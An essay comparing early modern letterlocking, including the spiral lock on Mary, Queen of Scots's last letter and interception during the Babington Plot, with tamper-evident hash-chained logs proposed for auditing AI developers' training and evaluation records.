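# Letterlocking and Tamper-Evident Logs of AI Training and Evaluation

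## The comparison between locked letters and sealed AI records

Letterlocking is the practice of folding, cutting and fastening a letter so that it serves as its own envelope. The Royal Society's *Letters locked* (2026) dates it in the Western world from the thirteenth century to the nineteenth, when mass-produced envelopes replaced it. Nobody could open the more elaborately locked letters without tearing or cutting a strip of paper, so a recipient who found the strip already torn had reason to think someone else had opened the letter. A tamper-evident log similarly reveals changes to digital files. Its keeper publishes a short fingerprint of the records, and if someone later changes a record, the records no longer match the fingerprint. Researchers now propose such logs for the records AI companies keep of how they train and test their models. Letterlocking is an appealing precedent for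 these logs, but it is misleading in some respects.

### A letter from 1587 and a test record from 2026

Mary, Queen of Scots, wrote her last letter at two in the morning on 8 February 1587, while a prisoner at Fotheringhay Castle in Northamptonshire. She was to be executed at eight. She asked her brother-in-law, Henri III of France, to pay her servants and have prayers said for her. According to the National Library of Scotland, which holds the letter, the finished sheets went into a packet that no one could tamper with unnoticed. *Unlocking history through automated virtual unfolding of sealed documents* (Dambrogio, Ghassaei et al., 2021) identifies the fastening as a spiral lock, in which a strip still attached to the letter passes repeatedly through the folded packet.

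Mary, Queen of Scots, had reason to lock her last letter. Francis Walsingham, Elizabeth I's spymaster, had intercepted her letters to the Babington Plot conspirators, which supplied the evidence against her. Her doctor, Dominique Bourgoing, took the last letter to France, but not immediately. He reported to Henri III later that year and presumably handed it over then. To tell whether anyone had opened it in the meantime, the king had only Bourgoing's word and the condition of the paper.

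An auditor in December 2026 is in a different position. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have just agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The agreement is with the Trump administration, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes it as nonbinding. Suppose a developer gives one of these auditors a file in which it reports that a certain version of its model refused 990 of 1,000 requests for help with dangerous tasks. The auditor did not see the test. The figure in the file may have been 930 last week, or the developer may have run the test four times and kept the best result, or tested a version other than the one it sells. The file would look the same in each case, because it has no creases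 like those in a folded letter to show what was done.

Auditors cannot yet look for themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products, and that when assessors do see internal material, the developer has substantial influence over the work's timing, scope and publication. The paper's definition of a proper audit requires "deep, secure access to non-public information". Even with such access, much of what an auditor reads will be the developer's account of past events.

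### Weights, evaluations, hashes and seals

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what output it produces for a given input. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. The developer feeds data to the model and adjusts the weights in small steps so that the output improves by some measure. Copies of the weights saved during the run are called weight snapshots. An evaluation is a test of a model, made up of questions or tasks, a rule for scoring the answers, and a result. All of these are recorded as files, which anyone with the right permissions can edit.

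Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, define a cryptographic hash function as one that compresses a document of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash, such that nobody can feasibly find two different documents with the same hash. Changing 990 to 991 in the test record produces an entirely different hash. A developer that publishes the hash on Monday therefore commits itself to one version of the record without revealing it. When the auditor receives the file on Friday, she computes its hash and compares it with the published one. A hash published this way is called a commitment, and a log links many such hashes together so that the removal of an old entry can also be detected.

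Both the strip and the hash provide tamper evidence, which means that interference leaves a sign an inspector can find. This is easily confused with tamper resistance, which makes interference difficult to carry out. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) separates the two by function. A lock delays an intruder, a burglar alarm reports the intrusion as it happens, and a seal leaves evidence for someone to find later. Johnston, who led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that studied ways of defeating seals, considers it wrong to call them "tamper-proof" or even "tamper-resistant", since many of them break easily, although they are difficult to repair. Such terms are still used, and the Royal Society writes of folds, slits and wax that "tamper-proof the letter".

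Secrecy is separate from tamper evidence. A letter in cipher may be unreadable to a spy who opens it, but if it has no lock, the spy can fold it up again and leave no trace. A spy can read a locked letter in plain French, but not without leaving evidence that it was opened. Letterlocking is therefore closer to hashing than to encryption, which keeps outsiders from reading a message. A paper lock and a hash both permit an act and expose it afterwards, though the lock exposes reading and the hash exposes changes to a file. Popular accounts tend to compare letterlocking with encryption instead. King's College London's *How letters were kept secure for centuries* (2025) reports that Jana Dambrogio and Daniel Starza Smith, who wrote a book on the history of letterlocking, regard it as in many ways the precursor of the encryption that protects emails and text messages.

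### Where the comparison comes from

Historians of letters and cryptographers have each connected paper with digital security, apparently without referring to one another. Ars Technica's *Mary, Queen of Scots, sealed her final missive* (2021) recounts that Dambrogio, a conservator at the MIT Libraries, coined the word "letterlocking" after she came across letters with odd slits and missing corners in the Vatican archives in 2000. Her *Historic Letterlocking* (2014) places the practice in a "10,000 year-old information security tradition", with examples from Mesopotamian clay bullae, lumps of clay used as closures, to the digital currency Bitcoin.

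That claim is a single sentence in an article about folding, with no supporting argument, and its earliest date is weakly supported. *Categories* (Dambrogio and Smith, 2016), in the field's online dictionary, dates its example of a clay bulla to 10,000 BCE but adds the words "assumed construction". Johnston says Egyptians were closing papyrus documents with clay and string shortly after 3000 BCE, which is early enough for the comparison.

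Dambrogio and colleagues make a more specific claim. Drawing on a study of 250,000 letters, they call letterlocking the "missing link" between the physical security techniques of the ancient world and modern digital cryptography. They also borrow a term from computer security, the man-in-the-middle attack, for the interception that a torn lock reveals. The "missing link" claim works well as a description of function, but showing descent would require evidence that the designers of digital systems learned from locked letters. The chronology makes this less likely, because the basic technique for chaining hashes appeared nine years before Dambrogio's find in the Vatican.

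In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, the cryptographers Haber and Stornetta (1991) started from paper methods of establishing when an inventor first wrote down an idea. Their examples are the laboratory notebook, with numbered pages sewn in and none left blank, and the letter that a person posts to himself and never opens. (The postmark dates only the envelope, which can be posted unsealed and filled later.) They observed that such methods assume that an examiner can inspect the record for signs of tampering and that another party, whose honesty people accept, has seen it. Both assumptions are doubtful for purely digital files, which are easy to change and where a change can leave no mark on the disk. They proposed protecting the data itself instead of relying on the medium, so that nobody could alter even one bit unnoticed.

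Bitcoin's founding document cites this work, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), and a company called Surety has used the method since 1995, publishing its current hash in the *New York Times*. The modern part of the connection Dambrogio draws from paper to Bitcoin is therefore real, but the connection is by way of the notebook and the unopened envelope.

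Nobody seems to have extended the comparison to AI records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hash-chained log that records the start of a training run, each saved snapshot, each evaluation, and the name of whoever approved a release. An auditor can recompute the chain to check that no one has altered the entries. The paper does not mention letters, and neither Dambrogio's historical work nor the cryptography establishes that the comparison holds for AI records.

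### Who trusts whom

The two situations line up as follows.

| | Locked letter | Sealed AI record |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the record | Sender | Developer |
| Holds it before the check | Carrier | Storage, often the developer's own |
| Checks it | Recipient | Auditor |
| Sign of interference | Torn or cut strip | Mismatch with the published hash |
| Main suspect | Carrier or interceptor | Developer, as well as any intruder |

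The problems with the comparison begin in the last row. Mary and Henri were on the same side, and the lock protected both of them against people in between. Other correspondents did not always trust each other. In January 1587, a month before Mary's execution, Elizabeth I sent a locked letter to Mary's son, James VI of Scotland, who had good reason to weigh Elizabeth's words carefully. He could tell from an intact packet that no one had opened the letter on the way, but not whether she meant what she wrote.

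An auditor mainly doubts the sender. The developer writes the record, has a commercial interest in what it contains, and often owns the storage too, which makes it both sender and carrier. Ojewale and colleagues allow for several arrangements, from a database inside the company to a ledger run by a neutral body. The choice matters because a company that controls both the records and the only copy of the hashes can change the records and recompute the hashes to match.

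A clay tablet that Johnston illustrates is a better precedent here than Mary's letter. The tablet is about 3,700 years old, comes from what is now the border of Syria and Turkey, and records the terms of a property transaction. It sat inside a clay envelope, and witnesses to the deal pressed their personal seals into the outside. Either party to a sale may later wish the terms had been different, so the protection had to come from third parties. For digital records, a witness is an independent party that stores or countersigns the hashes.

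### The argument by analogy

Set out in steps, the case for treating the paper lock as a precedent runs like this:

1. A recipient who finds a paper lock intact can conclude that probably nobody opened the letter on the way.
2. The conclusion is reasonable because opening leaves a mark that is hard to undo, and because the recipient can recognise the mark.
3. A change to a digital record leaves a comparable mark. The record no longer matches its published hash, nobody can feasibly make a different record match, and the auditor can carry out the comparison.
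4. The interference that an auditor has reason to fear is of the kind that leaves this mark.
5. An auditor who finds that record and hash agree can therefore rely on the record as a recipient relied on a locked letter.

How much confidence an intact lock justified depended on the skill of the people who opened letters for a living. The mathematics behind a digital seal is a good deal more reliable than paper, but the two signs of tampering are less alike than step 3 suggests. Henri could see a torn strip by looking at the letter alone, because the strip was part of it. A change to a file can be detected only by comparing the file with a number kept elsewhere, which is why Surety pays for space in a newspaper.

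The argument depends most on step 4, which has the least support. Auditors worry about intruders who edit old results, but also about what the developer does before anyone computes a hash and about results that never enter the log. Step 4 would hold if intruders were their main worry. Whether the analogy holds therefore depends on the kind of interference, and six questions about both the paper lock and the digital log help separate the kinds.

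1. Does the device reveal reading? For Mary this was a principal danger. The AI counterparts are the theft of a model's weights and an early look at confidential test questions.
2. Does it reveal alteration, where someone changes part of the contents and leaves the rest, such as one figure in a table of results?
3. Does it reveal replacement of the whole? A forger may destroy the original packet and supply a new one with a fresh lock, and a log keeper may discard an entire history and produce another that is consistent within itself.
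4. Does it reveal omission? A carrier can lose a letter on purpose. A developer can run five evaluations and record one.
5. Does it reveal falsehood at the time of writing, when the record was wrong before anybody sealed it?
6. Does the evidence last? Researchers needed a decade to work out how Mary had locked her letter, and an auditor may need to check a hash long after the developer has retired the model and the software that produced it.

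## How spiral and slit locks made an opening visible

Letterlocking dealt mainly with the first of these questions, whether a device reveals that someone has read a document. Reading a page normally leaves no trace, but a reader has to unfold a tightly folded letter first. If the sender had fastened the folds with something breakable, unfolding the letter would leave visible damage.

Unlocking History, the research group to which Dambrogio and Smith belong, defines a *locking mechanism* in the field's online dictionary as the part that someone must unfold, take apart, tear or undo to reach the text. Which of these actions is needed matters a good deal, because anyone could pull out a flap tucked into a fold and tuck it in again, but a torn strip stayed torn.

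### A strip cut from the corner of the page

*Other Locking Mechanisms*, part of a website on the letters of the Elizabethan noblewoman Bess of Hardwick, quotes Dambrogio's account of a simple slit lock. Dambrogio based the account on Italian monastic records and letters from the English court. The sender cut a wedge of paper from a corner of the letter, then folded the sheet, often four times horizontally and once vertically, into a small packet with one side free for the address. The sender stabbed a slit through all the layers near the sheet's loose edges and pushed the narrow end of the wedge through it, to about a quarter of the wedge's length. The sender then wrapped the wide end around the loose edges and onto a blob of wax, which covered the slit and the tail of paper sticking out of it, and pressed a seal into the paper over the wax.

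The wedge, its two ends joined with wax, now formed a closed band that kept the loose edges from separating. To read the letter, someone tore or cut the band, usually where it crossed the edge, and the written sheet unfolded without further damage. A skilled opener might instead lift or forge the wax seal. Bodleian Libraries' *Letterlocking* describes a workshop where participants opened such a packet. The flattened sheet had slits down each side and was missing a triangle from its lower right-hand corner. A single stab leaves a slit in every layer it passes through, so the slits line up again if someone refolds the sheet.

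BBC Future's *The Clever Folds That Kept Letters Secret* calls this design the triangle lock and says people used it across Europe from the 1400s to the 1700s. The lock looks flimsy, and Heather Wolfe, a curator of manuscripts at the Folger Shakespeare Library, recalls in Wolfe and Dambrogio (2014) that she understood how a thin piece of paper could be a lock only after repeatedly ripping models open and trying to close them again.

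A spy who tore the band would have had difficulty replacing it because of how the paper was made. Papermakers of the time formed each sheet by hand in a wire mould, which left a pattern of fine lines, and the fibres settled differently in every sheet. A wedge cut from the corner of a letter therefore continues the lines and fibres of the page around the gap. Dambrogio points out that a substitute would have to match both the gap's shape and the surrounding fibres. The spy could not cut a second wedge from the same corner, and cutting one from elsewhere in the letter would leave another hole.

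This protection is limited, because a substitute strip from a similar sheet might look right on the outside of the packet. The recipient would discover the mismatch only after opening the letter and laying the strip against the gap. It is uncertain whether recipients often did this.

### The spiral lock, step by step

In a spiral lock, one end of the strip remains part of the letter. The design is rare. Ars Technica counts a dozen examples, dated between 1568 and 1638, in the main study of the technique, by Dambrogio, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *The Spiral-Locked Letters of Elizabeth I and Mary, Queen of Scots*. One comes from Catherine de' Medici, the mother of Henri III, who sent it in 1570 to Raimond de Beccarie. Unlocking History has published instructions for remaking it:

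1. Fold the left margin inwards by about a finger's width and slice a narrow triangle out of the folded edge, without cutting it free. Unfolded, it becomes a dagger-shaped strip that sticks out from the sheet. Catherine's was 72 mm long and 13 mm across at its widest.
2. Fold the sheet repeatedly in both directions, always leaving the strip outside. Her page of 305 by 203 mm ended up as a packet of roughly 102 by 40 mm.
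3. Pierce the packet near its open edge with a bradawl, a small pointed tool. Fold the strip in half along its length and thread the tip through the hole.
4. Turn the packet over. Pierce it again, this time through the strip as well, thread the tip through, and press the strip flat.
5. Turn the packet over once more, pierce both packet and strip, and pass the tip through a final time. The strip has now wound around the edge of the packet in a spiral.
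6. Drip wax over the tip, lay a small square of paper on the wax and press a seal into it. Do the same on the other side, with a diamond-shaped piece, over the place where the strip passes through itself.

Steps 4 and 5 give the lock much of its strength. The later holes go through the strip as well as the packet, so each pass pins down the one before it. If the strip ran only through holes in the packet, someone who freed the tip could pull it back out. Senders could also moisten the strip so that the paper swelled and gripped the sides of the slits, then paste down the loose end.

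Opening the letter breaks the strip where it crosses the edge of the packet. One stump stays attached to the page, and other pieces remain stuck in the slits or under the wax. Catherine's letter still has such remnants, along with tears from its opening. Replacing this strip is harder than replacing a loose wedge because the strip is part of the page. A forger would have to join new paper to the stump invisibly or forge a copy of the whole letter on a fresh sheet.

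Mary, Queen of Scots, used a version with five slits. According to Public Radio East's *Experts crack the secret to last letter of Mary, Queen of Scots* (2021), a spiral lock takes more than 30 steps, and one wrong move means starting again, which was a real setback when people made paper by hand. Smith suggests in the same report that the effort may have been part of the message, since a spectacular packet showed the recipient how much trouble the sender had taken.

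BBC Future says Mary's lock needed no wax or adhesive. Another spiral lock, on a letter that an unidentified author sent to some city consuls on 16 December 1638, certainly used neither. Unlocking History records only folds, slits and the attached strip. The author also wrote across the strip and the panel underneath it, so anybody who replaced the strip would have had to forge handwriting that lined up with the writing on the panel.

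### Three conditions, and a royal lock that met none of them

In 2014 Dambrogio set out three conditions that a locked letter must meet to have the highest level of built-in security:

1. The strip comes from the letter itself.
2. An adhesive such as wax provides a second fastening.
3. Nobody can reach the text without tearing or cutting the strip.

Both the corner wedge and Catherine's spiral lock satisfy all three conditions. The third is the sender's goal, and the other two serve it. A strip from the same sheet is hard to replace, and adhesive stops anyone from unthreading it. The 1638 letter has no adhesive, so it fails the second condition, yet Unlocking History now gives it the top security score. That seems right if the threading alone holds the strip so firmly that it tears before it slides.

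Eighteenth-century French sovereigns used a similar-looking but much weaker lock. The earliest known example is on a 1704 letter from Louis XIV to Ippolita Ludovisi, Princess of Piombino. The same family archive in Rome holds 25 more letters with this lock, which Louis XVI and Marie Antoinette sent to a cardinal between 1775 and 1787. In Dambrogio's reconstruction, someone, presumably a secretary, cut a long dagger-shaped strip from a different piece of paper, possibly a remnant, and put wax or a damp starch wafer near its wide end. He folded the top of the strip down over the wax or wafer and pressed the royal signet into it. Then he cut a slit about 75 mm long through the folded letter, passed the strip's pointed end through the slit, brought it round the edge to the front and pushed it back into the slit between the two halves of the packet. The tip came out at the top, where he folded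 it over and tucked it out of sight.

The finished packet had a slit, a paper strip and the king's seal, but the wax stuck the strip only to itself, and nothing fixed it to the letter. A curious courier could untuck the tip, slide the strip out, read the letter and thread the strip back without breaking the seal. Dambrogio says that the letter would look secure at first glance but that the lock made it easy to open. She mentions only the first condition as unmet, but by her description the lock also fails the other two, because the adhesive does not hold the packet shut and no one has to tear anything to open it.

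This may not have bothered the senders. The only other removable lock Dambrogio had found among thousands of letters was on one from the Bey of Tunis to a president of the United States, and she wonders whether heads of state used the format for ceremony. But the lock misled any recipient who took the strip and seal as proof of privacy. It could also have misled historians, because only one of the 25 later letters still has its whole lock. Dambrogio notes that the fragments of 15 others, taken alone, would suggest that the wax had anchored the strip to the letter.

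### Sixty-four categories and a trunk of ordinary post

Dambrogio and colleagues built a general classification from their study of 250,000 letters. Every letter in it has a fold or a roll. *Manipulation* (Dambrogio and Smith, 2016) lists the other elements a sender could add: a tuck, a slit or hole, an adhesive, and any of three kinds of lock. A lock may come from another source, be cut free from the letter's own sheet, or remain attached to that sheet. Each of these six features is either present or absent, which gives the chart its 2⁶ = 64 categories. Some categories are hypothetical because the researchers have never found a letter that fits them.

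Each category has a security score of zero, low or high. Unlocking History's *security score* defines the score as a measure of both how difficult a packet is to open and how easily someone could open and close it without detection. The score therefore combines tamper resistance with tamper evidence, although only tamper evidence matters for the comparison with digital logs. The score excludes extras such as the handwriting across the strip in 1638, which Unlocking History's *security enhancements* treats as deterrents or means of authentication.

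The researchers score a packet by considering how its parts work together, which doesn't test it against a skilled opener. *Letterlocking*, a post on the computer security blog Shostack + Friends, similarly notes that the ratings compare letterlocks with one another. The blogger, who has spent time with people interested in tamper evidence, thinks he can see how to take a lock apart and put it back together. He doesn't demonstrate this, so it is weak evidence against the spiral lock in particular, but a high score is also weak evidence that nobody could defeat that lock.

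The Brienne Collection, a trunk of undelivered post from The Hague dating from around 1700, gives some idea of how common the strong locks were. Recipients then paid for delivery, and the postmaster Simon Brienne and the postmistress Marie Germain kept unclaimed letters in the hope of payment. The trunk holds 577 packets that nobody has ever opened and 1,706 opened items that Dambrogio and colleagues count as locked letters. They could assign 1,475 of the opened letters to a single category.

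| How the sender closed the letter | Security score | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Folds only, or folds and a tuck | Zero | 44 |
| Folds and an attached flap or strip, without adhesive | Zero | 1 |
| Folds and adhesive | Low | 760 |
| Folds, a tuck and adhesive | Low | 612 |
| Folds, adhesive and an attached flap or strip, with or without a tuck | Low | 47 |
| Folds, adhesive and a separate lock from another source, without a slit | Low | 2 |
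| Folds, a slit, adhesive and a separate lock from another source | Low | 9 |

Of the 1,706 opened letters, 45 scored zero and 1,430 scored low. The remaining 231 could belong to more than one category, but every candidate category also scores zero or low, so none of the opened letters had a high-security lock. About 93 per cent of the classified letters relied on folds and adhesive, with or without a tuck, and only nine had a strip through a slit.

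These figures describe one postmaster's unclaimed mail, sent decades after the last known spiral lock, and the letters of ambassadors and spies in wartime might look quite different. Dambrogio and colleagues see a shift in the collection from tucking towards packets that resemble modern envelopes. Still, the figures suggest that Mary's letter was not typical. Most people who locked letters in this period accepted a fastening that someone with warm wax and patience might restore. If locked letters are a precedent for sealing AI records, the strong version of that precedent rests on a few unusual letters.

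The strength of a lock was not always visible from the outside. DB-1976, one of the unopened Brienne packets, has a separate paper strip. From the outside, it could have belonged to category 15, which scores low, or category 23, which scores high. The chart's numbering implies that the two differ only in whether the strip came from another source (category 15) or from the letter's own sheet (category 23). The folds could easily hide the place where a strip had been cut from the sheet. Researchers used an X-ray scan to reconstruct the unfolded letter on a computer, which showed that the packet belonged to category 15. A recipient in the 1690s would have had to open it to find out.

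Some senders seem to have exploited this uncertainty. Elizabeth I closed an April 1585 letter to Sir Ralph Sadler with a two-piece lock cut from other paper. Unlocking History lists both a booby trap and "fake security" among the letter's features and scores it low. BBC Future describes the opposite approach in an intelligence letter sent from Italy in 1601, which looked like a simple pleated letter but had a hidden strip inside that gave way when someone opened it. A spy who saw only the pleats would have expected to close it again easily.

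### An inspection that only one person could make

If Henri III had found the strip on Mary's letter torn, he would have learned only that the packet had probably been open. Elizabeth's officials, a jailer or Mary's own doctor could have torn it, and perhaps a rough journey could have too. The damage would not have shown when the strip tore, or whether the person who opened the letter had read it through, copied it or merely looked inside.

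The rightful reader also destroys the lock. Wolfe and Dambrogio report that having to "ruin" a sealed model to get at the text puzzles and delights almost everyone who encounters one. The recipients of real letters had to do the same. Raimond de Beccarie presumably made the tears in Catherine's letter, but a spy would have left much the same ones, so a lock could convince only someone who saw the packet before it was opened. If Henri had complained to Elizabeth that her officials were reading his post, a torn strip would have proved very little, because he could have torn it himself. With a hash, any number of people can repeat the comparison without destroying the evidence.

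Historians face the same difficulty centuries later. Dambrogio told Inside Science that folding sequences are ephemeral, "just like a sneeze", and that opening a letter destroys the evidence of them. Once a letter lies flat, it may be impossible to tell whether the sender had tucked one panel into another, which is the main reason 231 of the Brienne letters have no single category. Unlocking History can only narrow a spiral-locked letter from Elizabeth I to Henri III to three categories, all high-security. Other letters have lost the lock itself, and Dambrogio and Smith warn that these may be put in the wrong category as a result. The researchers compare many damaged letters to work out how the originals functioned. Smith explains in Atlas Obscura's *What Did People Do Before Envelopes* that a tenth letter with different damage sometimes supplies what nine others are missing. A recipient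 had no such collection and had to judge a single packet when it arrived.

He also had to know what an intact one looked like, which people today often don't. Conservators at the British Library mistook the fastening slits in two early modern letters for damage and patched them, according to Bess of Hardwick. Milovanovic, who catalogues archives at the Royal Society, says people routinely ask conservators to clean the dirt from old creases, although the pattern of dirt records how the sender folded the letter.

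People who sent and received locked letters all their lives were better placed, but their knowledge was uneven. Charles I of England once wrote that he knew a note came from his supporter Jane Whorwood by how she had folded it. His father, James, admitted to a Venetian diplomat in 1603 that he could not open letters from the Doge of Venice without breaking the seal, and the diplomat had to open one for him.

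Henri III could probably recognize a spiral lock. His mother had used them, and Elizabeth had sent him a spiral-locked letter in the 1570s. But he could not know in advance that Mary had used one on her last letter unless she found some other way to tell him. Someone who had torn the strip could have trimmed off the rest, folded the sheets more simply and delivered a packet with nothing visibly broken. The slits would still have been in the paper, but Henri would have had to notice them and remember what they were for.

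## How letters were opened or replaced without detection

A paper lock or seal fails as evidence when someone interferes with a packet and the recipient believes that nobody has. An interceptor can open the packet and restore it, substitute a counterfeit for all or part of it, or read the contents without opening anything. Restoration and substitution still work on modern packaging. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006), in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, report opening and reclosing blister packs, foil liners and police evidence bags. They repaired or hid the damage, or replaced the damaged part with a counterfeit or a genuine part from another package.

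### Mary's post in 1586

For about six months before the Babington Plot collapsed, the English government read the secret letters of Mary, Queen of Scots, without her noticing. She was imprisoned at Chartley in Staffordshire, where her keeper, Sir Amias Paulet, had closed every private route for letters except one that Walsingham controlled. Gilbert Gifford, a double agent, offered to carry her post, and a brewer from Burton took it in and out of the house with the beer. Pollen (1922), in *Mary Queen of Scots and the Babington Plot*, thinks the letters travelled in a corked tube that fitted through a barrel's bung-hole.

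The brewer showed each outgoing packet to Paulet, who looked it over and gave it back. The brewer then handed it to Gifford, whom he believed to be Mary's loyal servant, and Gifford secretly returned it to Paulet. This let Paulet check on the brewer, because if a packet he had seen did not come back through Gifford, the brewer must have sent it some other way. Thomas Phelippes, Walsingham's codebreaker, deciphered the letter, either at Chartley or in London. Arthur Gregory, whom Pollen calls Walsingham's "special expert for resealing opened packets", closed it again, and Gifford delivered it to the French embassy.

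Mary wrote in cipher, but this gave her little protection because her correspondents had just changed their ciphers, and Phelippes copied the new keys as they passed through the same channel. The extra handling did not cause a suspicious delay either. One of her letters took two months to get from Chartley to Paris, and Gregory and Phelippes needed very little time by comparison.

The interceptors also avoided some of the resealing. Early in 1586 Mary asked for all the packets waiting for her at the embassy, and told the sender to enclose them in a small box or a bag of strong leather. Gifford treated this as permission to open thick packets and make them lighter, or to put more into thin ones. He could then break a seal without restoring it, since Mary no longer expected every packet to arrive as its sender had closed it.

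Walsingham also noticed how packets were closed. On 2 August he complained to Phelippes that one from Paulet was "more carelesly made up" than earlier ones, and wondered whether this was deliberate.

Gregory's own contribution is harder to establish. Pollen says that Walsingham "would have" given him a letter from January 1586, but this is an inference from Gregory's usual job. In *The Gallows Letter*, Bryson (2022) confirms that Walsingham's men unsealed and resealed the correspondence but doesn't explain how.

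### Wax seals and paper locks

Governments later made resealing letters routine office work. Samuel Morland, an English diplomat and inventor who served both Oliver Cromwell's government and Charles II, built devices for opening letters, copying them and counterfeiting their seals. He demonstrated them to the king in 1664, and the Great Fire of London destroyed them two years later. Morland kept his methods secret, so his claims about the devices are better known than how they worked.

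By the eighteenth century several European courts had black chambers, offices that opened other people's mail in bulk. The staff of the best-known one, in Vienna, received the embassies' post early in the morning. They melted the seals, copied whatever seemed important, closed the letters with forged seals and returned them in time for delivery the same day.

All of this evidence concerns wax, which softens when warmed and hardens again as it cools. An opener can therefore lift a seal whole or press a copy of the signet into fresh wax, but can't restore a torn strip of paper in the same way. The black chambers also flourished after the spiral lock had gone out of use. The Vienna openers' success is therefore little evidence of how they would have fared against Mary's last letter.

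There are only opposing opinions on whether spiral locks could be opened without detection. King's College London says any attempt to tamper with one would have been evident to the recipient. Adam Shostack, writing on the Shostack + Friends Blog, has a hunch that he could reassemble a lock, but he has not tested it. He adds that the CIA's manual on "flaps and seals", the craft of opening mail secretly, doesn't seem to mention letterlocking, though he did not check it closely.

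These opinions conflict less than they seem to, because a strip can be beyond repair while the packet still looks intact from the outside. Someone could settle the matter by giving replicas of one spiral-locked letter to skilled openers, then asking people who know the design to pick out the ones that had been opened. Without such a test, it is reasonable to call the lock hard to reassemble, but not impossible.

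### The postscript that Mary did not write

An interceptor who can close a letter convincingly can also change what is in it. On 17 July 1586 Mary wrote to Anthony Babington, a Catholic gentleman who was planning to free her and have six men kill Elizabeth. Before sending the letter on, Phelippes added a postscript in Mary's cipher. Writing as Mary, he asked for "the names and qualities of the sixe gentlemen", supposedly so that she could advise them further, and for the names of everyone else who knew of the plan. His draft of the postscript survives in his handwriting.

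This was a partial substitution, since most of what Babington received was genuine. Phelippes had the key to the cipher, so text he forged could pass as the real writer's. Gregory's skill with seals allowed a packet with altered contents to arrive looking untouched.

Babington received the letter on 29 July and answered on 3 August without naming the six. Walsingham wrote to Phelippes that day that he feared the postscript had aroused suspicion, but it may not have. In his reply, Babington was as devoted to Mary as before and blamed an informer named Maude for the danger he was in. He also sent the reply through the usual channel, which he probably would not have done if he had recognised the forgery.

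Accounts differ on how much else Phelippes changed. Bryson says Walsingham also had several passages of the letter amended. Pollen thinks the postscript was the only forgery, because Babington and several other people who knew of the letter independently described its main points. His conclusion is more persuasive because he was a Jesuit who plainly sympathised with Mary and might have been glad to blame Phelippes for the passages most damaging to her. But nobody can check it against the original, because Babington burned the letter, as Mary had asked.

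The best chance of exposing the forgery came after the arrests. Babington mentioned the postscript in his first confession, but when his interrogators showed him a copy of the letter without it, he attested that the copy was correct. Pollen argues that if Babington had insisted on including the postscript, Mary's secretaries would have recognised it as false when they came to sign the same copy. One of them, Gilbert Curll, testified that he had locked the English draft in a trunk. The prosecution never produced this draft, and Pollen suspects that Phelippes destroyed it. The seal could not have helped at this stage, because detecting the change required comparing what Mary had sent with what Babington had received. The government that had made the change held both the prisoners and the papers.

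### Reading a letter that stays shut

Some interceptors read letters without opening the envelope. Anderson (2020), in *Security Printing and Seals*, describes how the Tsarist police in the nineteenth century used forked sticks to wind up a letter inside its sealed envelope, pull it out, read it and put it back. His students found ways to read the PINs that banks send customers in tamper-evident mailers. The customer is supposed to pull a tab to see the number, which leaves visible damage. With early versions, the students could read the PIN by holding the mailer at a shallow angle to the light. With later ones, they filtered a scanned image, or transferred the printing to another sheet with a hot iron or solvents.

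These tricks would not work well on a tightly folded letter, where many layers of writing overlap. In 2021 Dambrogio and colleagues overcame this problem with X-ray microtomography, which combines X-ray images taken from many angles into a three-dimensional map of an object's density. Ink containing a heavier element such as iron, copper or mercury appears brighter than the paper around it.

The scan shows a block of crumpled layers, which a computer program then unfolds. First it looks for the middle of each layer of paper and joins the points it finds into surfaces. This usually recovers 50 to 80 per cent of the packet, in 10,000 to 20,000 separate pieces. The program flattens each piece with as little stretching as possible, then extends the pieces into the gaps and merges those that meet.

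The program works on the folded and flat versions at the same time to avoid joining the wrong layers. If two points almost touch in the packet but lie far apart on the flat sheet, they belong to different layers, and the program keeps them separate. Finally, it transfers the brightness of the scan to the flat sheet, producing an image about as sharp as a 668-dpi digital picture. A second image shows the creases, which the program finds by measuring how sharply the paper bends.

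Dambrogio and colleagues tested the method on DB-2040, a Brienne letter that was already open, and the result closely matched a photograph of it. They then applied the method to three unopened packets. One of these, DB-1627, had an addressee's name on the outside, but no one living had read its contents. The packet, which is still shut, is a letter dated 31 July 1697 from Jacques Sennacques to his cousin Pierre Le Pers, a French merchant in The Hague. Sennacques wanted a certified copy of a death notice for a relative, Daniel Le Pers.

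The method has several weaknesses:

- Where layers press tightly together, the program may be unable to tell them apart. Thick ink, glue, wax and the sand that writers used to dry their ink cause similar trouble.
- Seals that contain red lead or strands of metal distort the scan, so the researchers avoided packets that had them.
- Carbon-based ink has nearly the same density as paper and can be invisible. In DB-1976, one of the other unopened packets, the scan showed the folds but no discernible ink.
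- Small errors accumulate as the program merges the pieces. Parts of DB-1627 are missing from the final image, and one piece with writing on it is in the wrong place.
- Paper that heat, water or decay has badly warped may not flatten properly.

Nobody could have done this to a letter in 1697, so it takes nothing away from what an intact lock told its recipient then. It does change what the same lock can prove today. An unbroken strip shows that the packet has probably stayed folded, which used to be good evidence that the letter had stayed private. (A digital file is easier still to read without leaving a mark.)

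### Tests on 244 modern seals

Johnston's team at Los Alamos systematically tried to defeat modern seals. *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports on 244 designs, from cheap mechanical seals to electronic ones costing up to 10,000 times as much. The team counted a seal as defeated only if the attacker removed it and resealed the container, with the original or a counterfeit, without the inspector detecting it.

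The team defeated all 244 seals, including some used in nuclear applications, with tools and supplies that almost anyone could buy. It developed 393 attacks in total. The figures below are for the fastest attack on each seal, carried out by one well-practised person using low-tech methods.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
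| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Expensive seals were hardly better. Each extra dollar in price added an average of 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat a seal. These times exclude practice, though, and Johnston says becoming proficient at an attack often took much longer than thinking of it.

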